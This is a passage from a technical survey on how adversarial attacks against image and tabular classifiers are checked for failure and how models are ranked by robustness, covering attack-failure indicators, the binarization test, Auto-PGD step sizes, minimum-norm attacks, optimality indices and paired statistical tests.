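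To test their diagnosis, Wang and colleagues replaced the step count with the probability margin in a similar reweighting scheme. With a ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 36.32% to about 44% under AutoAttack, but by only about one point under PGD-100. This suggests that the step count is the weaker measure, but some of the improvement could come from the formula that turns the measure into a weight, which also differed between the two versions.

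Reweighting by margin didn't beat standard adversarial training either. In the main comparison, it scored 44.22% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.90% for standard training. Margin weights did help TRADES, another adversarial training method, which improved from 48.10% to 50.60% when Wang and colleagues added them. So the step count explains GAIRAT's poor result, but a better measure of closeness isn't enough to make reweighting worthwhile.

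### JPEG compression

Some defences compress an image before classifying it, to remove any adversarial perturbation. JPEG compression rounds away fine detail, which may include the attacker's changes. The rounding also makes the true gradient useless to a naive attack, so an evaluator can easily mistake a stalled attack for robustness.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several such defences on ImageNet, using a smooth approximation of JPEG to get usable gradients. Their default attack used only 10 PGD steps. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy with JPEG compression fell to 0.24% for a ResNet-50 and 0.04% for a vision transformer. Breaking the JPEG defence required a different gradient, as breaking GAIRAT required a different loss, but with that gradient a short run was enough.

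Learned compression models that reconstruct realistic images did better. CRDR, for example, kept 21.18% accuracy with the ResNet in its most realistic setting and 8.60% in its least realistic one. Räber and colleagues argue that this advantage is not gradient masking. Their argument is supported by their use of the most effective of several adaptive attacks for most of the defences, but accuracy after 10 steps is a looser upper bound for a model whose accuracy could still fall. At 16/255, CRDR's accuracy was down to 7.98%.

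Other researchers, including Räber in an earlier paper, have run the compression and decompression several times in a row. Each extra cycle adds computation to every attack step and more rounding for the gradient to pass through. The step count doesn't include the added computation, which is a real burden on the attacker. It does rise if the worse gradient misdirects the search, which may have nothing to do with robustness.

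## Checking that the attack itself has worked

A model can survive an attack because it is robust or because the attack was faulty. Per-step diagnostics often show which, and they are probably more useful for this than for ranking models directly. This check has to come before any ranking, because a faulty attack tends to overstate some models' robustness far more than others'.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

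*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes six automatic tests, each of which detects one kind of fault and indicates how to repair it. The evaluator computes two of them on ten inputs before the attack and three from the finished attack. If the attack still fails for no visible reason, the evaluator computes the sixth, again on ten inputs.

*Unavailable gradients* is active if the input gradient is zero or computing it returns an error. Some part of the model then has no usable derivative, perhaps because it rounds its input or its output has saturated. The repair still uses that part to compute the prediction, but treats its derivative as the identity when computing the gradient.

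*Unstable predictions* tests whether the loss is too noisy to follow. The evaluator measures the loss $L_0$ at the input and $L_1$ to $L_s$ at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001, and computes

$$V(x) = \min\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\; 1\Big)$$

A value of 10% or more activates the indicator. The fix is to average the loss over many random draws before each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EoT). Because $V$ is a relative change, it depends on the logit scale. On a confidently classified input, multiplying the logits by 10 makes $V$ about ten times larger, so a smooth model with very large logits could falsely activate the indicator.

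*Silent success* means that the attack fooled the model at some step but continued and ended at a point that the model classifies correctly. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD returned this last point in four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Returning the best point on the path fixes the problem. An evaluator who records steps to failure can detect silent success without an extra test, because the affected inputs have a step count but are still counted as robust.

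*Incomplete optimization* uses the loss trajectory. If $B_t$ is the highest loss that the attack has reached by step $t$ of $n$, the indicator measures how much of the total rise came in the last $k$ steps:

$$D(x) = \frac{B_n - B_{n-k}}{B_n - B_0}$$

Pintor and colleagues write the attack as lowering a loss, which gives the same number. They set $k$ to 10 and flag the input if $D$ is at least 1%. The fix is to use a larger step size or more steps. With these settings, the indicator flags any input on which a 10-step attack raises the loss at all, because the last ten steps are the whole run. It can also flag an input that the model already gets wrong, where a further rise in the loss does not change robust accuracy.

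The *transfer failure* check applies when the evaluator can't compute gradients through the defended model and attacks a substitute instead. It flags inputs that fool the substitute but not the real model. To fix the failure, somebody has to design an adaptive attack by hand, with a substitute and a loss that include every part of the defence.

The *unconstrained attack failure* check removes the perturbation budget. The attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else, so an adversarial input must exist, and failing to find one means the attack is flawed. The usual cause is a flat region or a poor local optimum. The fix is to change the loss, which is also hard to automate.

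### What the repairs did to published defences

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The table's last column gives the lower of two results from Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, run once with cross-entropy and once with the difference of logits ratio.

| Defence | Main faults found | Original attack | Repaired attack | Auto-PGD |
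|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% | 28% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32% | 0% | 12% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% | 0% |
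| Turning a weakness into a strength | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% | 3% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% | 51% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% | 2% |

An adversarially trained network that they attacked for comparison kept 48% and activated none of the indicators. Judged by the original attacks, five of the seven defences look better than that network. After the repairs, none keeps even 10%. (The datasets differ, so this isn't a strict ranking.)

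Some of the repairs were simple. For ensemble diversity, which combines several deliberately different networks, raising the number of steps from 10 to 100 was enough. The evaluations of deep neural rejection and Turning a Weakness into a Strength, two defences that try to detect attacks, had used a version of PGD that follows the raw gradient instead of its signs, so small gradients gave tiny steps. The repair for k-winners-take-all took more work. This defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss jump between neighbouring inputs, and the repaired attack averaged over 2,000 random points. Silent success affected 23% of the images for this defence. If that is a share of all 100 images, counting those successes alone would have lowered the defence's accuracy from 67% to 44%.

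Auto-PGD did about as well as the attacks repaired by hand on four defences and much worse on the other three, where the gradient was noisy or didn't exist. On several defences, its results also depended heavily on the loss it used. Defensive distillation's accuracy under attack was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with the other loss.

The evidence for the indicators is weaker than these drops suggest, because Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose evaluations others had already shown to be wrong. The exception is deep neural rejection, which nobody else had broken and which one of them had helped develop. Pintor and colleagues also set the thresholds using readings from the same models, according to an appendix in the preprint of *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). This hardly matters for unstable predictions, since $V$ averaged at least 0.41 for the two noisy defences and at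 most about 0.03 for the others. For incomplete optimization, the average for ensemble diversity was exactly 1, as it has to be for a 10-step attack.

False alarms are a bigger concern. Only two sound evaluations served as controls, those of the adversarially trained network and an undefended one. When Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six further defended models, five of them from RobustBench, all six activated the unconstrained-failure indicator. The attack failed on two to five of the ten inputs for the RobustBench models and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, but they report no repaired attack that lowers any of the six accuracies. An activated indicator is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show whether the published figures overstate robustness or by how much.

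### Planting an adversarial input

The six indicators detect known symptoms, and an attack with none of them may still be weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a binarization test, which alters the defended model so that an adversarial input certainly exists within the budget. If the original attack can't find it, the attack's failure against the real model is little evidence of robustness.

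The evaluator repeats the following steps for each test image:

1. Draw random points around the image, some well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. Run all the points through the network without its last layer, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new linear last layer with two classes, which must put the clean image and every inner point in one class and every edge point in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
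4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original model's, because some attacks fail only when logits are very large or very small.
5. Attack the altered model from the clean image, and record whether the attack reaches the other class.

Every edge point is an adversarial input for the altered model. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

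Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries, because the score means little if the task is too easy. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the task doesn't separate good attacks from bad ones. Adding inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the edge points makes the task harder. They advise starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, and an attack that never reaches that rate has failed the test.

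Results for one defence show that the score can reflect an attack's strength. The defence kept 32.32% robust accuracy under its original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD, and 0.71% under FAB, the minimum-perturbation attack in AutoAttack. As the task got harder, the scores of both PGD attacks fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. The attack has to find a planted input that the detector accepts in the first version, and one that the detector rejects in the second. The second version exposes attacks that ignore the detector.

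The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Two of the 13 had not been broken before. For a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack scored only 0.04, which led to the discovery that the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this bug and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0 and cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1%. For a detector by Yang and colleagues, the scores were 0.26 and 0.63 because the attack did not account for the detector. A new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

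These two cases are better evidence than anything in the first table because the test came before the break. The test also had two misses. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation used it against the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test did not reveal this error because the altered model classifies every clean image correctly. In the other, the task was too easy, since random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

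The improved attacks that broke four of the defences still failed the test, so a low score doesn't make an attack useless. All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the results don't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model. The test may also miss weak attacks when there are only two classes. GAIRAT probably misled PGD by spreading the gradient over many rival classes. If so, a task with only one rival class would remove that difficulty, and the weak attack might pass.

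### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Some attacks use these readings while they run. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and decides at checkpoints whether to halve it. Croce and Hein place the first checkpoint 22% of the way through the run. Each later interval is shorter than the previous one by 3% of the run, with a minimum of 6%. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the attack explore the box with large steps before it settles on one area.

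At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

Suppose the loss rose on 16 of the first 22 steps. This is below the threshold of 16.5, so the attack halves its step size from 2ε to ε and restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. An attack bouncing between two points raises the loss on only half its steps, so it meets the first condition for halving. A longer cycle with three rises and one fall would not meet the first condition but would meet the second, because it never improves on its best loss.

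Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small. Mean robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

Auto-PGD's step-size rule makes step counts harder to interpret because its checkpoints depend on the planned length of the run. A 100-step attack and a 1,000-step attack can diverge after step 22, so the same input may fail at different steps in each. The survival curve at step 50 gives the result of a 50-step attack when the step size is fixed, but not with Auto-PGD, so evaluators should compare its step counts only between runs of the same planned length.

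### Stopping when PGD revisits a point

PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum computes its next point from the current point alone. If the model has no random components and the attack returns to a point it has already visited, it will cycle through the same points indefinitely. None of those points fooled the model, so further steps cannot succeed. Doldo and colleagues therefore store a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and end the search when one recurs.

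Most of the loops form on the edge of the budget. The gradient points to a higher loss outside the budget, the projection pulls the input back, and the attack alternates between two points on either side of the best one it could reach. An evaluator can detect this by computing gradient alignment from the signs of the gradient. On one CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between successive steps settled near 0.7, so about 15% of the signs flipped each time, while the cosine between steps two apart settled at exactly 1.

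The savings below are for the same 12 RobustBench models and 1,000-step limit as before. Robust accuracy was identical with and without early stopping.

| Dataset | Reduction in attack steps |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90–92% for four models, 42% for one |
| CIFAR-100 | 96% for two models, 2% for two |
| CIFAR-10 | 95–96% for two models, 46% for one |

The largest absolute saving on ImageNet reduced the total from 33.8 million steps to 2.8 million. On the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no saving, the attack rarely repeated itself before the limit, and surviving images used about 983 steps on average. Running time fell by nearly as much as the step count in most cases, but rose by up to 2% on those two models.

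Cycle detection also improves the survival data by separating inputs caught in a loop, which will never fail under this attack, from ordinary censored samples, which might have failed at a later step. The looping inputs may still fail under a different attack. When Doldo and colleagues used the steps saved by cycle detection for new random starts, robust accuracy fell by as much as 0.34 points on the CIFAR models, so a few of the stuck inputs did have adversarial examples.

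They also report that plain PGD often beats Auto-PGD, a result that the checks in this section would help to assess. On a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, they measured 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under plain PGD. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on the same model with the same loss and budget and got 59%, though on only 100 images. A fault in the 69.35% run still seems more likely than a real weakness of Auto-PGD.

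### Doubling the number of steps

The simplest test of convergence is to double the number of steps and see whether more inputs fail. Carlini and colleagues include this test in their checklist, along with a plot of attack success against the number of steps and a search over step sizes. For PGD with a fixed step size, a single run of $2T$ steps is enough, because its first half is the $T$-step attack. The extra failures are $S(T) - S(2T)$, the drop in the survival curve over the second half.

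If that drop is large, the original attack was too short. A drop of zero shows only that this attack, with this step size, loss and starting point, gains nothing from the extra steps. An attack with a zero gradient or one stuck in a loop also passes this check. GAIRAT would have passed too, or nearly, since more steps hardly lowered its accuracy. A small sample can also miss a real drop. If none of 100 surviving inputs fails in the second half, the true share that would fail could still be about 3%.

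*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026), a study of security classifiers, has one case that step doubling would catch and one that it would miss. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions from 43 features of network traffic. They scored each attack by the network's average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower score means a stronger attack. PGD, with ten steps of 0.01, was weaker than the one-step fast gradient sign method. The table's third column is the step size multiplied by ten, capped at the largest budget.

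| Attack | Step size | Farthest it can move a feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Full budget | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD-10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD-10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD-10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD-10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

PGD beats the one-step attack only at the step sizes that let it reach the edge of every budget. Ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature by at most 0.10, so the attack could not use the whole budget at six of the nine non-zero budgets tested. Rajhans and Khawarev instead blame the projection at small budgets, and they treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30. They also call the effect specific to normalized tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images. Doubling the number of steps would almost certainly have exposed the problem, because the attack was still moving toward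 the edge when it stopped. So would checking that the iterative attack beats the single-step one, which is also on Carlini and colleagues' checklist.

Step doubling would miss the failure of an attack called ZOO on XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, on a phishing dataset. ZOO estimates the gradient from tiny changes to the input, but XGBoost's output stays constant over small regions and then jumps, so the estimates are mostly zero. Rajhans and Khawarev raised the number of steps from 20 to 50, 100 and 200, and the average accuracy stayed at 0.920. Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradient, reduced it to 0.362. The samples were small, with 50 inputs for the ZOO sweep and 300 for Square Attack, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

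The same limits apply to a defence that uses a step sweep as part of its evidence. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) build an image classifier from coupled oscillators, units that repeatedly adjust to their neighbours, and start them in random states. They report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a version of AutoAttack for randomized models. That is slightly above the best result on RobustBench's main track, which uses the standard version. Most strong models on that track needed adversarial training, but this one does not use it. Such a good result from such a different method calls for unusually strict checks.

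Habibi and colleagues check their attack by running PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and five random restarts. If the result stayed the same as the steps increased, that would rule out an attack that is merely too short. The more likely problem is the random starting state, which makes the gradient noisy at every step, and extra steps don't remove that noise. They average over 5 random draws in the PGD sweep and 20 in AutoAttack. The repaired attacks of Pintor and colleagues averaged over 200 draws for random input transformations and 2,000 for k-winners-take-all. Those defences differ from the one tested here and may need more averaging, but varying the number of draws would be more informative here than varying the number of steps.

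Habibi and colleagues also use Square Attack and adversarial images made on a separate ResNet-50, neither of which uses the model's own gradients. These are better evidence against gradient masking than the step sweep. The binarization test would be a useful addition, since the network ends in a separate classification layer that an evaluator could replace. Habibi and colleagues also trained versions with fixed starting states, which remove the noise and allow a direct test with standard AutoAttack.

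## Ranking models by the smallest successful perturbation

An attack that passes all of these checks can still give step counts that depend on its step size, loss and path. The main alternative to counting steps is to measure the smallest perturbation that makes the model fail, and to rank models higher when their inputs need larger perturbations. An attack can only give an upper bound on this minimum, but the true minimum doesn't depend on the attack.

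### How a minimum-norm attack searches

PGD fixes the budget and tries to raise the loss inside it. A minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget. It tries to solve

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that the model misclassifies } x+\delta$$

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built such an attack from Auto-PGD. It works as follows:

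1. Estimate the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient, as if the model were linear, and use it as the first radius.
2. Take an Auto-PGD step and pull the result back inside the current radius.
3. If the new point fools the model, shrink the radius toward the smallest successful perturbation so far. If it doesn't, enlarge the radius.
4. Make smaller changes to the radius as the run goes on. At checkpoints, halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial input.

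An ordinary fixed-budget attack can also estimate the smallest successful perturbation if it is run several times with different budgets. Dong and colleagues choose the budgets by binary search, as does *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023). On the two-pixel model from earlier, PGD succeeds at a budget of 0.10, fails at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, and succeeds at 0.09375. The minimum perturbation is therefore between 0.0875 and 0.09375, and its true value is 0.0929. In a deep network, only the upper end of such a range is certain, because an attack can fail at a budget even when a successful perturbation exists within it.

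### Distance curves and step curves

Let $D$ be an input's minimum perturbation, with $D = 0$ if the model gets the clean input wrong. The robustness–perturbation curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \Pr(D > \varepsilon)$$

A single set of smallest perturbation sizes, one per input, gives a model's robust accuracy at every budget. The curve of robust accuracy against budget starts at clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this curve to describe robustness without first choosing a threshold.

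This survival curve is plotted against perturbation size, rather than against the attacker's effort as the step-count curve is. In a linear model the two curves give nearly the same information, but in a deep network the step count also depends on how indirect a path the attack takes.

Distance has two advantages over step counts for ranking models. A better attack can only lower the smallest perturbation found so far, which moves the estimate toward the true value. Step counts have no true value to approach, and a better attack can raise or lower them. Distance also mostly avoids censoring, since a large enough change will fool any model that responds to its input at all. However, the distance curve doesn't show how hard the adversarial input was to find, which matters if the attacker pays for each query.

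### Rankings change with the budget

Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy curves of two leading defences, TRADES and PGD adversarial training, cross under white-box attacks. TRADES is more accurate at ε = 0.05 and less accurate at ε = 0.15. PGD training is also more accurate on clean images, with 87.3% against 84.9%, so the curves cross at least twice. TRADES is the better of the two for small perturbations. Its lower accuracy at ε = 0.15 matters less, because that budget is about 38/255, nearly five times the usual one, and changes of that size are easy to see.

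Other crossings occur at ordinary budgets. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). The table shows the networks' error rates converted to robust accuracy.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
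| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three leading conferences reported results at only one budget.

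Comparing models at a single budget is especially misleading if that budget was used in training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Risse and colleagues saw the slope of the curve change at about the training budget. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary only just past that distance. The gap between models can also change a lot even if their curves don't cross, as it did for the two Fashion-MNIST models when the budget doubled.

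Papers that use different perturbation budgets can reach contradictory conclusions. One benchmark found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and another found no advantage. Liu and colleagues, who plotted curves for 55 ImageNet models, attribute the conflict to the benchmarks' different budgets.

Scionis and colleagues measured the instability on 30 defended models by running AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement reflects small differences in score. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, six of the CIFAR-10 models score between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a shift of three points could move a model five places.

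### Scoring the attacks

Every measured curve depends on the attack used to measure it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original code, on up to nine models. It limited each attack to 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query.

For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier. An attack's score depends on the area under its own curve,

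$$\text{AUREC}_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. The Attack Optimality Index is

$$\text{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{AUREC}_{a^*}}$$

where $a^*$ is the frontier. The rectangle $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area left by an attack that never succeeds. The index therefore gives an attack's reduction in area as a share of the best reduction found.

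Suppose two attacks on Model A find these distances on four images, in units of 1/255.

| Image | Attack X | Attack Y | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The frontier reaches zero at 8, so the rectangle has an area of 8. The area under the frontier is 5, the mean of its distances. The area under Attack X's curve is 5.25, because its distance of 10 counts as 8 in the integral. Attack X's index is therefore (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5), or 0.92, and Attack Y's is 0.75. Together the two attacks have an index of 1, because each finds the smallest change on the images where the other doesn't.

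No implementation in AttackBench reached 100% on average over the models. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, and the best version of plain PGD scored 93.2%. Steps to failure is easiest to interpret with a fixed step size, but none of the top-ranked attacks used one.

The choice of library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, Auto-PGD's score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with the original code but about 26% with the ART library. ART's version uses five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of queries before it could try small perturbation budgets. It might do much better with a higher query limit. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97.0%, perhaps because the two use different losses by default. A model tested only with a weaker version would look far more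 robust than it is.

### An ensemble with a query budget

Scionis and colleagues pool seven minimum-norm attacks that complement each other, though not every attack works in every norm. They test ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 (the number of values the attacker changes). A single run takes up to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. The pool also includes random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

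The ensemble starts empty. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gives more queries to whichever run raises the average AOI most per added query, until it has used all the queries allowed. Scionis and colleagues chose the allocations on 17 models and tested them on the other 13, with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it later.

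The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Norm | Models where the ensemble's AOI is at least as high | Models where its robust accuracy is at least as low | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

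The last two columns use the standard budget for each norm. The ℓ2 result is the most useful because it shows that AutoAttack can overstate robustness by several points. One ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack but 15.5% under the ensemble.

The ensemble's ℓ∞ advantage in AOI is less convincing. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and interpolated linearly between the results. All the ℓ∞ gains are below one point, and the interpolation could account for part of them. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, which needs no interpolation, AutoAttack is slightly stronger.

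### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank the models, Scionis and colleagues construct a second frontier. For each image, they take the largest of the distances that the ensemble found on the different models:

$$d^*_{\text{def}}(x) = \max_{f} d(x; f)$$

This defence frontier describes an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares a model's area with the frontier's:

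$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{AUREC}(f)}{\text{AUREC}^*_{\text{def}}}$$

Both integrals run to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero. Suppose Model B has distances of 5, 5, 5 and 1 on the same four images as Model A. The defence frontier is then 5, 5, 6 and 8, with a mean of 6. Model A's mean is 5 and Model B's is 4, so their indices are 0.83 (5/6) and 0.67 (4/6).

The area under the whole curve always equals the mean distance, so the DOI is a model's mean minimum perturbation divided by a constant, and it ranks the models in a pool by mean distance. Adding a very robust model lowers all the other models' scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. A score of 0.8 means little outside its pool, because it depends on which other models are included.

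The pool of attacks, however, can change the order. Under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, model C15 was third with 4,000 queries, at 60.3%, just ahead of C8 at 59.8%. With 12,000 queries, C15 fell to 56.8% and C8 rose to 63.4%. More queries can't lengthen C8's distances, so its score rose only because the frontier's distances shrank more than its own. Six of the eight rankings kept the same order at all three query totals. This suggests the search has nearly converged, but only for these attacks. All of them use white-box gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can't properly test defences that mask gradients.

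The index requires a choice of norm, though not a budget, and that choice can change the ranking. Model C6 ranks first among the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ but sixteenth under ℓ2. C8, which was trained against ℓ1 attacks, ranks first under ℓ1 but sixteenth under ℓ∞.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that areas aren't comparable between models with different clean accuracy. This is a serious problem when scoring attacks, so the AOI corrects for it. It matters less when ranking models, since an image the model misclassifies without any attack has no protection and should count as a distance of zero. But a low DOI can then mean either short distances or poor clean accuracy, so evaluators should report clean accuracy alongside the DOI.

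### What averaging over budgets hides

Model A has the higher DOI in the example, but at a budget of 4.5/255 Model B still classifies three of the four images correctly, while Model A classifies only two. The table shows the same reversal for two real CIFAR-10 models, attacked under ℓ2 with the largest ensemble.

| Model | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Rank | DOI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C19 | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
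| C8 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |

A team that expects attacks of size 0.5 should prefer C19, which is eight points better at that size, but the DOI ranks C8 higher. Ranking by the DOI amounts to assuming that the attacker's budget is equally likely to be anything from zero to the largest distance in the pool. If the team knows the deployment budget, it should read the curve at that point, and if it knows only a range, it can average the curve over that range. Scionis and colleagues similarly advise choosing between defences by where along the curve robustness matters most.

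A model can also get a high average by being very robust on a few images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show this for a closely related score, the average certified radius, in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and proves a radius within which that answer can't change. The average certified radius is the mean of these radii, with wrong answers counted as zero.

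Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes. One always predicts the same class, so it is right on half the inputs and noise never changes its answer. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

| Noisy copies per input | Always the same class | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

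The order reverses twice as the number of copies grows, and above 200 copies the useless classifier always ranks first. The bias seems to have affected real research too. On CIFAR-10, training methods with a high average certified radius did worse on hard images than simple training on noisy images did.

The DOI has the same weakness. A CIFAR-10 model that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of images, and no attack can change its answer. Even if the evaluator records the distance for each of those images as 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ change, the model's mean distance is 0.10. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the median distance for TRADES under an iterative attack was 0.037. The "cat" model is an extreme case, but a training method could also raise its DOI by giving up some accuracy to make the remaining correct answers harder to change.

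### Ordering two upper bounds

Scionis and colleagues suggest running the 4,000-query ensemble on a new defence and comparing the resulting curve with an established defence's curve from 12,000 queries. If the new curve is lower everywhere, the evaluator can reject the new defence without running more queries, because they could only lower its curve further.

That correctly predicts what the full ensemble would report, but it doesn't prove which model is more robust. Suppose an attack leaves Model A with 60% accuracy and Model B with 55%. These are only upper bounds on the true values, which could be 40% for A and 50% for B. Proving that A is better requires a lower bound for A above 55%, which an attack can't provide. Such reversals happen in practice, as GAIRAT's did under AutoAttack.

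The size of the gap and the variety of attacks still count as evidence. In Scionis and colleagues' example, the rejected model has 36.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 and the established one has 66.7%. AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, gives almost the same figures. To reverse the ranking, an unknown attack would have to succeed on nearly half of the images that the established model still classifies correctly under attack, but on few of those that the rejected model does. Rejecting the new defence is sensible here, but would not be if the gap were two or three points.

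### Sampling error and paired tests

Even a perfect attack measures robust accuracy only on a sample of images. With 10,000 images and a robust accuracy of 70%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0046$$

so the 95% interval is about ±0.9 points. With the 1,000 images per model that Scionis and colleagues used, it is about ±2.8 points. Their two highest ImageNet scores at the standard ℓ∞ budget are 54.1% and 54.0%, a difference of one image.

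These intervals are too pessimistic for comparing two models on the same images. Some images are hard for every model, and an unlucky sample lowers both scores together. A paired test removes this shared variation by looking only at the images on which the models disagree. If the models are equally robust under the attack, each disagreement is like a coin toss. With $b$ images that only A survives and $c$ that only B survives, McNemar's test computes

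$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

and a value beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be chance. In the table, A has 70% robust accuracy and B has 69%, on 10,000 images.

| Only A survives | Only B survives | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 3.8 |
| 1,050 | 950 | 2.2 |
| 2,170 | 2,070 | 1.5 |

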